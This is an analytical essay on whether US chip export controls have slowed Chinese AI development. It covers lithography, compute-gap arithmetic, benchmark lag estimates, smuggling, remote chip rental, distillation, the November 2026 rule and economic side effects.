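To make many more AI chips, China would need more lithography machines, and it still buys nearly all of its advanced ones from ASML. It imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024 and still provided roughly 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026, according to a report carried by Euronext. James (2026) found in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that Chinese companies build about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

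EUV machines are much harder to build. The machine makes EUV light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns them into a gas hot enough to give off the light. Ordinary lenses absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors, which alone take months to make.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers completed China's prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen in early 2025, partly with components salvaged from older ASML machines. By that December, it produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. The team has struggled most with the optics, which ASML gets from the German company Zeiss.

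In October 2026 a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, showed a separate EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports that it produces 15 watts and is three to five years from mass production. ASML's customers began mass production with sources of about 250 watts. Each wafer needs a certain amount of light, so a machine with a weaker source must expose it for longer and processes fewer wafers an hour. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, thinks China may publicise its prototypes partly to persuade Washington that export controls are pointless.

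AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates more systematically when China might produce chips commercially with its own EUV machines. The first method assumes China will need the same 23 years that passed between the start of commercial EUV development in 1997 and TSMC's use of the machines for 5nm chips in 2020. Counting from the start of China's effort, in 2015 or 2021, gives a date between 2038 and 2044. The second method treats the Shenzhen prototype as roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which gives 2037 to 2039. The same two methods suggest the mid-2030s for Chinese DUV machines that can make 7nm chips in commercial quantities.

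These dates are consistent with the 2030 target in Shenzhen, which is for the first working chips rather than mass production. ASML built its first prototype in 2001, and its customers didn't sell chips made with EUV until 2019. However, the forecast is based on one company's history, and China has advantages that ASML lacked. It knows which design works, employs people who helped build it, and can spend public money without waiting for a profit. But its suppliers are less experienced, and its chipmakers have been reluctant to use Chinese lithography machines while they could still get ASML's. The ASML comparison is good evidence against mass production this decade, but weaker evidence that China will need until the late 2030s.

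### Can abundant energy make up for weaker chips?

Huang replied that China can power more chips. Since AI work divides easily among many processors, he asked Patel why China couldn't combine four or ten times as many 7nm chips.

China can technically make up for weaker chips by joining more of them together, and Huawei does. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend 910Cs into one system, while Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 more powerful chips. The memory totals for Huawei's system are based on Epoch AI's figures for each chip. Its performance figure comes from a reader's comment on ChinaTalk, but agrees with Epoch AI's estimates for the 910C. The power comparison is from Semiconductor Engineering.

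| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (quadrillion operations a second) | About 300 | About 180 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 1,229 | 576 |
| HBM (terabytes) | 49 | About 14 |
| Power for the same throughput | 4 times Nvidia's | – |

On paper, Huawei's system is faster and has more than twice the memory bandwidth. Patel objected that HBM2 is much slower than newer memory, and Huang replied that Huawei is a networking company, which is a fair answer for a whole system. Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but it hasn't said how many chips each contains.

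In practice the advantage is smaller. Chips that work together have to keep exchanging results, and each 910C can send the others less than half as much data as an Nvidia chip can. Huawei's next system will link up to 8,192 chips, but data between distant chips will pass through shared connections that can become congested. Huawei's software is also less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia.

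The bigger problem is how many chips the method uses. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* quotes McGuire's summary, that what counts is the quality of the chips times their quantity. With electricity included, a country's compute is the smaller of two amounts:

- the number of chips × the performance of each chip
- the power available × the performance per unit of power

New power stations give a country more compute only if it has more chips than it can already power, because they don't increase its supply of chips.

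China's AI computing is almost certainly limited by its supply of chips rather than electricity. If each chip uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, the 1.5 million chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026 would need about 2.3 gigawatts, less than a thousandth of China's generating capacity. To match Nvidia's output that year, Huawei would need to make about 45 million Ascend 950s, 30 times as many as expected. It would also need far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its scarcest component. Huawei's CloudMatrix system uses about twice as much HBM as Nvidia's system for the same peak computing performance.

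Huang is right that cheap power makes inefficient chips worth running. It also lets China keep old chips in service for longer, but it doesn't increase the supply of new ones.

### Where is the United States vulnerable?

The American lead in chips depends on factories that the United States doesn't control. TSMC has begun production in Arizona, but most of its advanced capacity and much of the packaging and assembly remain in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most of Nvidia's new supply within weeks. SMIC could keep making chips for Huawei, at least until it ran short of foreign parts for its machines, so Huawei might produce more new AI chips than Nvidia. American companies would still have the chips already in their data centres, so they would lose their lead only gradually.

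Even in peacetime, Nvidia can grow only as fast as TSMC does. Patel cited a SemiAnalysis estimate that AI chips would take up 60% of TSMC's 3nm capacity in 2026 and 86% in 2027, which leaves little capacity to take from other customers. Huang thought manufacturers could remove any such bottleneck in two or three years.

He was more worried about electricity, which he said already limits the United States. Nvidia may sell 5.9 million chips this year. Assuming each uses 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, they would need about 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors. Nvidia sells to many countries, but its largest customers are American companies. Those companies have to find sites, connect them to the grid and hire enough electricians, and chips sit idle until there is power to run them.

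Power is scarcer in the United States than in China, so the United States gains more than China would from each improvement in chips' performance per unit of power. The American power shortage could still let China narrow the gap in working compute without making any more chips, if American data centres fall far enough behind Nvidia's chip deliveries.

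## Have chip restrictions slowed Chinese AI?

American export controls have probably slowed Chinese AI by a few months. China's factories make far fewer AI chips than American companies can buy, but Chinese companies also use foreign chips, some of them illegally. Nobody can measure the delay directly, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Analysts can only estimate how far behind a compute shortage should put Chinese models, measure how far behind they are, and watch what happens as the United States closes the ways around the controls.

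### How far behind should a compute shortage put China?

Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A company can double it by using twice as many chips or by finding a method that needs half the work. Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor k every year, and the follower always has 1/G as much. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown G times. If that takes T years, then k^T = G, so:

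model lag in years = ln G / ln k

(ln is the natural logarithm.) If k is 12, a sixfold compute gap puts the follower about 9 months behind, and a twelvefold gap puts it 12 months behind.

American companies control about seven times as much compute as Chinese companies, according to Colin Kahl's figures. Dan Wang gave a similar ratio for compute capacity in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026.

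The growth rate, k, is less certain. It would be 12 if, for example, compute grew fourfold a year and algorithms became three times as efficient. Patel told Huang that the computing power Nvidia supplied was more than tripling each year, and the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Multiplying those figures gives a k of about 7.5. But METR tentatively found that Anthropic's models had started to improve about twice as fast as before. If that were true of every leading company, each year would bring two years' worth of growth, and a k of 12 would become 144.

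| Compute gap | Lag if k = 7.5 | Lag if k = 12 | Lag if k = 144 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 7 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 7 times | 12 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 12 times | 15 months | 12 months | 6 months |

Halving China's compute adds only three or four months to the lag in the first two columns, and less than two months in the third. Faster progress shortens the lag in time without bringing the follower any closer in ability. The third column assumes that China's progress speeds up as much as America's, which is unlikely if the speed-up comes from models that American companies keep to themselves.

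The formula makes two other large assumptions: that both countries spend the same share of their compute on training, and that they have the same algorithms. American companies serve many more paying customers, so Chinese companies may be able to put a larger share into building models. If their share were twice as large, a sevenfold gap in total compute would be a 3.5-fold gap in training compute, and the lag at a k of 12 would fall from nine months to six. If American companies also had secret methods that were twice as efficient, the lag would go back up to nine months.

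The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's claim that tighter policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it strengthened its restrictions. That would give a lead of 12 to 14 months in the first two columns, near the bottom of Anthropic's range. A 24-month lead would need 56 times as much compute if k is 7.5, or 144 times as much if k is 12. Chip controls alone are very unlikely to achieve that, so a 24-month lead would also require American companies to keep their methods and their models' outputs from Chinese rivals.

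### How far behind are Chinese models?

Most estimates of the lag look backwards. They take the best Chinese model and ask how long ago an American model was equally good. That requires a single score for models that have taken different tests, and several groups get one from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In the version used by CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is:

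p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. CAISI used this method to test DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. The evaluators used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to them before seeing any results.

On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 matched American models that were only two months old. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the company conceded in its technical paper that V4 was three to six months behind. CAISI found little difference between V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on public mathematics tests, with scores of 97% and 100% on one of them. On an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for tests they have seen, so the unpublished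 test is better evidence of general ability. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open-weight models were four to six months behind closed ones on public tests, but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. By that measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026. This is a rough guide to the gap between Chinese and American models because many of the best open models are Chinese.

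The British government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity tasks (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Open models had lagged by six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months.

The lag looked shortest in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put K3 less than two months behind on Artificial Analysis' index, which heavily weights short programming tasks and work as an agent. K3 was four to five months behind on an early estimate of its ECI score.

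K3 did much worse at breaking into software. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested whether models could turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. But K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, so it could still be dangerous to a poorly defended company.

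| Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI | Two Chinese models and closed models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 and American models on the ECI, July 2026 | 4–5 months |
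| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models on cyber tasks, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Some well-known figures for the gap are percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10–15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7%. These figures are hard to compare with a lag in months because when the best models are close to full marks, even a large improvement raises the score only slightly.

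The most recent estimates are at the longer end. Wang wrote in November that American laboratories were six to nine months ahead. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

Measuring the lag from models already released may also understate how long China will need to catch up. scaling01's trend lines suggest that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview in about March 2027, 11 months after Mythos's restricted release. The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI had not tested Mythos on its index, so scaling01 had to convert scores from Anthropic's own version of the index.

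### Is the lag shorter than the formula predicts?

Most of the measured lags are between four and eight months, while a sevenfold compute gap should produce a lag of nine months if k is 12, or a year if k is 7.5. Faster progress may explain part of the difference. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the average eight-point gap between open and closed models in early 2026 would equal a lag of about seven months. The measured lag was four months, probably because American models had started improving faster than that.

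A comparison of training runs suggests that something else was also helping China. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, with about a sixteenth of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, released three months earlier. With equally good algorithms and a k of 12, K2 Thinking should have been more than a year behind. Its ECI score was about the same as those of the best American models from spring 2025, so it was around seven months behind. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but that figure would have to be too high by a factor of nearly four to remove the difference.

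Moonshot may have used better methods, learned from American models, or put more work into what the benchmarks test. Better methods would be evidence for Huang's view that researchers can make up for missing chips. If Moonshot learned from American models, it benefited from its rivals' compute as well as its own.

### What do Chinese companies say about compute?

Leaders of Chinese AI companies have said for years that they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three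 to five years at 20% or less. Anthropic quotes an unnamed executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge".

Anthropic contrasts these executives with Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile, probably to influence American policy. But the executives have motives too, since a chip shortage is a convenient excuse for a late model, and complaining about it may help a company get import permits or public money. The companies' behavior is better evidence. They pay to rent American chips abroad even while their government urges them to buy Chinese ones, and they would have little reason to rent them if they already had enough compute.

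### How do Chinese companies get round the controls?

The simplest way around the restrictions is smuggling. In the largest known case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At about $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be around 60,000 chips. They would add less than a tenth to the computing power that Huawei's chips should provide in 2026, but they would be enough for a large training run. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators find, so the total could be much larger.

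Renting chips abroad is probably more important. Until November 2026 it was largely outside the controls, which covered the sale of chips rather than their use over the internet. Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) reports a finding by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

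The case of Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, showed how hard it can be to police this market. American officials were investigating whether it supplied compute from American chips to Chinese customers. The New York Times reported in 2025 that it had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. According to Rhodium Group, leaks in November 2026 revealed a personal relationship between Jensen Huang and a Megaspeed executive, and Huang resigned at the request of Nvidia's board. Press reports then alleged that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had delayed action against Megaspeed for months. On 23 November, Commerce added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply.

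Rhodium forecasts that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be six times what Chinese companies can use, including abroad. It expects the gap to be 12 times if the United States stops the smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. On these figures, the three sources would supply about half of China's compute. By the formula, losing that half would add about three months to the lag if k is 12.

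Distillation gives Chinese companies some of the benefit of American compute without American chips. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, and can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. This saves compute because the weaker model no longer has to attempt each problem many times to find a good answer. American companies generally forbid distillation and don't offer their models in China, so developers there use false accounts and intermediaries.

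Early in 2026, Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to distillation by Chinese companies. By September it had observed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to 陳 (2026), in *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期*. The increase could come from more distillation, better detection or both, and only Anthropic can see the records. In July, Moonshot denied that its K3 model's performance came from distillation and credited its own changes to the model's design.

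Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on American models' output. The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why K3 was so much weaker at cyberattacks than at other tasks. That is possible, since a model trained on another's output learns little about subjects that the other model refuses to discuss, but Moonshot may not have trained K3 for such work.

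Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation is most useful to a company that is behind, because training on another model's answers mainly passes on abilities that model already has. This training also takes a fair amount of compute, so chip controls and limits on distillation reinforce each other.

### What does the November 2026 rule change?

The rule that took effect on 19 November is the first serious American attempt to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad. BIS issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Morrison Foerster explains that exporters need a licence for any data centre abroad that will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold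 equals about 750 H100s or 330 of the newer B200s.

A Chinese company's foreign subsidiary counts as Chinese. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay below the limit by splitting a cluster between connected buildings. The rule also applies when someone resells the chips or starts using them for Chinese customers after the original export. Data centres that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. If they keep renting it out without one, they "face future export restrictions".

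The rule affected the market within days. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and The Information reported that Moonshot had cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to 陳. Moonshot has rented more compute in Europe and plans to discuss training on Chinese chips. The same limit applies to European data centres, so moving there would help only if Moonshot stayed below it, got a licence or avoided detection.

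Several ways round the controls remain:

- A company can rent fewer than 750 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres. At the speed DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, 750 chips could complete the final training run in about five months. K3 has more than four times as many parameters as V3, so the largest models would be much harder to train this way.
- An exporter needs a licence only if it knows who will use the chips, which gives customers a reason to hide behind shell companies.
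- The rule controls exports, so it doesn't stop Chinese companies from renting chips in data centres inside the United States.
- It makes an exception for some commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people. The same chips can train language models, and officials may find it hard to check what a customer is running.
- It doesn't stop distillation or the licensed sale of H200s to China.

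The government's power over chips that are already abroad is also uncertain. BIS can stop a data centre from buying more chips, but Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier rentals "significant but contestable". A company that doesn't plan to expand has less to lose by ignoring those claims.

### Does a short lag mean that the controls have failed?

People who consider the controls a failure can point out that China gained ground while they were in force. Kahl thought Chinese models were about six months behind in late 2025, down from one or two years not long before. But the controls were weaker for much of that time than their history suggests. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which Nvidia sold legally until October 2023.

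China might have been behind even without controls, because its companies spend far less on AI than American ones do. The controls cause some of that difference, since companies can't spend money on chips they aren't allowed to buy, but American companies also have much larger revenues. Suppose, purely for illustration, that China's compute gap would have been 3.5-fold without controls, compared with sevenfold today. If k is 12, the controls would then account for about three months of China's lag, and its lack of money would account for the rest.

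Europe is a useful comparison because its companies can buy Nvidia's best chips. Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored 135 on Epoch AI's ECI. Alibaba's Qwen3, released about a week earlier, scored 139. Access to chips is clearly not enough to put a company at the frontier, and China's researchers and investment have kept it ahead of Europe despite the restrictions. We can't tell from this comparison how far ahead China would be if it could buy the same chips.

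A short lag is consistent with three explanations. The controls may fail because Chinese researchers can do nearly as well with less compute. Chinese companies may still get enough American compute and model outputs to keep up, despite the controls. Or the controls may take years to have their full effect, because companies can use the chips they already have until these become too old or too few. More than one of these explanations may be true.

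The best recent evidence that the controls leak is what happened when two ways around them, distillation and foreign compute, began to close. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, according to a source quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute, which Chinese data centres would be unable to make up for. Its next model, Kimi K4, could then slip to the middle of 2027.

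These reports come from anonymous sources, and AI companies often miss deadlines for other reasons. Z.ai's delay can't have had much to do with the November rule, which had only just taken effect. Both companies have also started to adapt. Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says can match models three or four times as large. Moonshot has reportedly begun distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). That will help Moonshot less if those models are weaker at the tasks it wants its own models to learn, or if Google and Meta shut it out too.

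The next year should help distinguish between the explanations. If Chinese researchers can do without American compute, the lag on private tests should stay about the same after February 2027, even for companies that lose their foreign data centres. If China has stayed close because of leaks in the controls, the lag should grow soon after the leaks close, and companies that depend on foreign chips should fall behind Chinese rivals that have enough chips at home. Moonshot would be an early test of this. If the controls mainly work slowly, the lag should grow over several years whatever happens to Moonshot, because American companies would install new chips faster than China can.

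Such a test will work only if the United States enforces the rule and leaves its other policies alone. If it also lets China buy more H200s, or if American models suddenly start improving much faster, the lag could change for reasons unrelated to remote access. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate what China can achieve with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. They ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. If China relies heavily on distillation, its progress would slow too, because there would be fewer new abilities to copy.

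The lag also doesn't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which a chip shortage limits. Lin's complaint that customers used up most of Alibaba's compute was partly about this limit. Chinese companies can release a model that nearly matches the American ones but be unable to offer it to as many people or run as many copies for research. To measure this effect, analysts would need to track what Chinese companies charge for their models, how often they limit customers' use, and how much compute they have left for experiments.

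## Do chip restrictions strengthen the rival's industry and cost the country that imposes them?

American restrictions have helped Chinese chipmakers win customers they struggled to win before, and they have cost some American companies sales. There is much less evidence that these effects outweigh the compute China loses. Slowing Chinese AI by a few months would still be a poor bargain for the United States if it ended up with a stronger Chinese chip industry and a weaker American one. Critics describe four ways this could happen:

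- Chinese chipmakers gain guaranteed customers, because buyers can't get American chips or fear losing them.
- Chinese AI companies learn to do more with less compute.
- American companies lose revenue and spend less on research.
- Developers in China, and later elsewhere, stop building on American technology.

### Do controls give Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers?

A ban on foreign chips gives a new domestic chipmaker customers before its chips are good enough to attract them. It needs those early customers because sales pay for factories, and every batch of wafers helps engineers find the causes of defects.

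China was trying to build its own chip industry long before the American controls. Its government made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2006 and set up a national chip fund in 2014. In 2015 it published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan for advanced manufacturing, with targets that included making EUV machines by 2030. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* uses this history to argue that China did not need American controls to want its own chip industry. It also points out that China came to dominate the production of solar cells and the machines that make them without American export controls.

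CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* takes nearly the opposite view. It estimates that China has put $150 billion of public money into chips since 2014, with disappointing results for years. The government wanted domestic companies to supply 70% of the country's chips by 2025, but they supplied about 30%. On this account, Chinese factories turned to Chinese machines only once they feared losing foreign ones. Chinese chipmaking equipment had 10–15% of its home market before the controls, and its share rose from 25% in 2024 to 35% in 2025.

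The two papers disagree partly because they cover different years. The market figures in *The True Impact* stop at 2023, before the jump in equipment sales. The jump fits the idea of guaranteed demand, but fear of the controls wasn't the only cause. Chinese factories had stockpiled foreign machines, which may have delayed their orders for Chinese ones. The Chinese government reportedly told telecom operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027, and in May 2024 it put another $47.5 billion into chips, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*.

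China's fear of being cut off from American technology began before most of the controls. In April 2018 the United States cut off chip sales to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers assigned more than 800 people to replacing American technology, although no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. Lifting today's controls might therefore do little to bring such customers back, since they would still expect new ones. Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips while Washington was willing to sell them, so some of the guaranteed demand for Chinese chips now comes from the Chinese government.

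*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect of an earlier American rule, the 2007 restrictions on exporting goods with military uses to China. Officials had planned to cover 77 product categories but dropped 18, which gave the researchers a comparison group. Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods raised their research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41%, relative to companies that had imported the dropped goods. Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patent applications.

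This is the best causal evidence that controls can stimulate a rival's industry. But the affected companies' total imports of the restricted goods fell by 55%. Patents don't show whether the companies found equally good substitutes, and an advanced AI chip might be much harder to replace than many of the goods in the 2007 rule.

Companies that the United States restricts by name seem to shrink. Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit that works for the US government, compared Chinese companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones between 2012 and 2024. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found that listing cut revenue by 58%, employment by 33% and assets by 36%, but generally didn't put companies out of business. The true losses may be smaller, because the data can't show whether a listed company moved its business to a new one. The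 result is compatible with the 2007 study, since a company can spend more on research while its sales fall and its suppliers grow.

Chinese AI chipmakers are growing. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the market research company IDC, cited in ifeng's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Nine of the 11 Chinese chipmakers IDC tracks increased their shipments. Without controls, many of their customers would probably have bought from Nvidia.

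Whether this growth makes up for the lost imports depends on how fast imports and domestic production would each have grown. In an invented example, China at first imports four times as much new compute each year as it makes. Its own production grows by 50% a year if it can import and by 70% under a ban.

| Years after the decision | Ban | Sales allowed, imports stay level | Sales allowed, imports grow 50% a year |
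|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 6.3 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 8.4 | 9.1 | 25.3 |
| 6 | 24.1 | 15.4 | 57.0 |

If China's chip imports would have stayed level without the ban, it takes a little over four years before China adds more compute each year with the ban than without it. If imports would have grown by 50% a year, it takes nearly 13 years. Nvidia's chips improve quickly, so imports would probably grow if the US kept licensing newer ones and China let companies buy them.

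The example also holds only if a protected chip industry can expand, and the controls on equipment and memory make that harder. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, and more demand wouldn't relieve its shortage of high-bandwidth memory. Guaranteed demand will matter much more once China can make enough of its own memory and lithography machines.

### Does a shortage of chips make Chinese AI more efficient?

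A company with few chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less computation. The controls would backfire in this way only if the extra efficiency produced by that pressure outweighed the compute China lost. Companies with plenty of chips also look for better methods, to build better models and serve more customers.

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, examined whether software developers and researchers responded to the controls. They counted forks on GitHub, a website where developers share code, in the weeks before and after four American policy events between 2022 and 2024. A fork is a copy of a project that a developer makes in order to work on it. They found that forks of language model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the group they associated with China, or about one extra copy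 of each project every seven weeks, and by 0.012 in the American group.

Their design can't show that the controls caused this. They guessed developers' locations from the time of day, counting every fork timestamped before 6 p.m. as Chinese and every later one as American. If the timestamps are in universal time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese group includes forks made throughout the European working day and the American morning. One of the four events was the CHIPS Act, which mainly subsidised American factories. Other news also fell close to the events. DeepSeek released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 controls, and developers might have copied more language model projects for that reason alone.

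Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers about saving compute after 2022, compared with American researchers. But they counted contributions to such papers, not their share of all AI research. That count could have risen without any shift towards efficiency, because Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall. Jin and colleagues write only that the controls are "associated with" these changes.

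Their paper is more useful on who adopted the models. American and Chinese researchers mention open Chinese models at similar rates, and researchers at American companies use them too. American patents almost never mention them, perhaps because lawyers prefer not to disclose their use. American companies can copy the published methods that make Chinese models efficient, so efficiency does little to close the compute gap, but it helps Chinese models win users abroad. China had made open-source software part of its national strategy before the 2022 controls, so Chinese developers would probably have released many open models anyway.

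### How much revenue have American companies lost?

In October 2025, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had gone "from 95% market share to 0%" in China (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive in late November 2026, after an 11-day absence, following pressure from the US government.

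Nvidia still had an estimated 34% of China's AI-chip market in the first half of 2026, ahead of Huawei's 28%, according to IDC figures reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments had fallen by 44% to 678,000 chips. IDC did not say which products it counted, or whether they included advanced chips that Nvidia can't legally sell to China. The first reported deliveries of H200s came in August, too late to explain the 34%. Huang's figure of zero therefore doesn't describe Nvidia's position in 2026, but he may have meant the data centre chips that Nvidia itself sold to Chinese customers at the time.

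Nvidia also recovers some of the missing revenue through indirect sales. It still makes a sale when a data centre in Singapore buys its chips and rents them to a Chinese company, or when a smuggler buys them from a distributor. ChinaTechNews puts the Nvidia shipments that Megaspeed arranged at $7.5 billion or more.

Huang has complained that the controls handed Huawei a $50 billion market. If that is a yearly figure, it equals about 11% of Nvidia's annual revenue at its recent pace. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reported that the company expected about $130 billion in the next quarter. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reported that this forecast left out the licensed chips Nvidia had stopped shipping to China. As long as TSMC can't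 make enough chips to meet demand, Nvidia can sell much of what China doesn't buy to other customers. The loss would matter more if demand elsewhere fell.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at American companies after the government restricted sales to one of their Chinese customers, and compared them with companies of similar size in the same industry. When the government announced the restriction, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than expected. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost $130 billion.

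The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the government had not restricted, probably because they feared these customers would pass the goods on. They formed at least 60% fewer new relationships with Chinese customers. Over the next three years, they did not replace the lost business with new customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their revenue, profits and employment fell, but they did not significantly cut capital spending.

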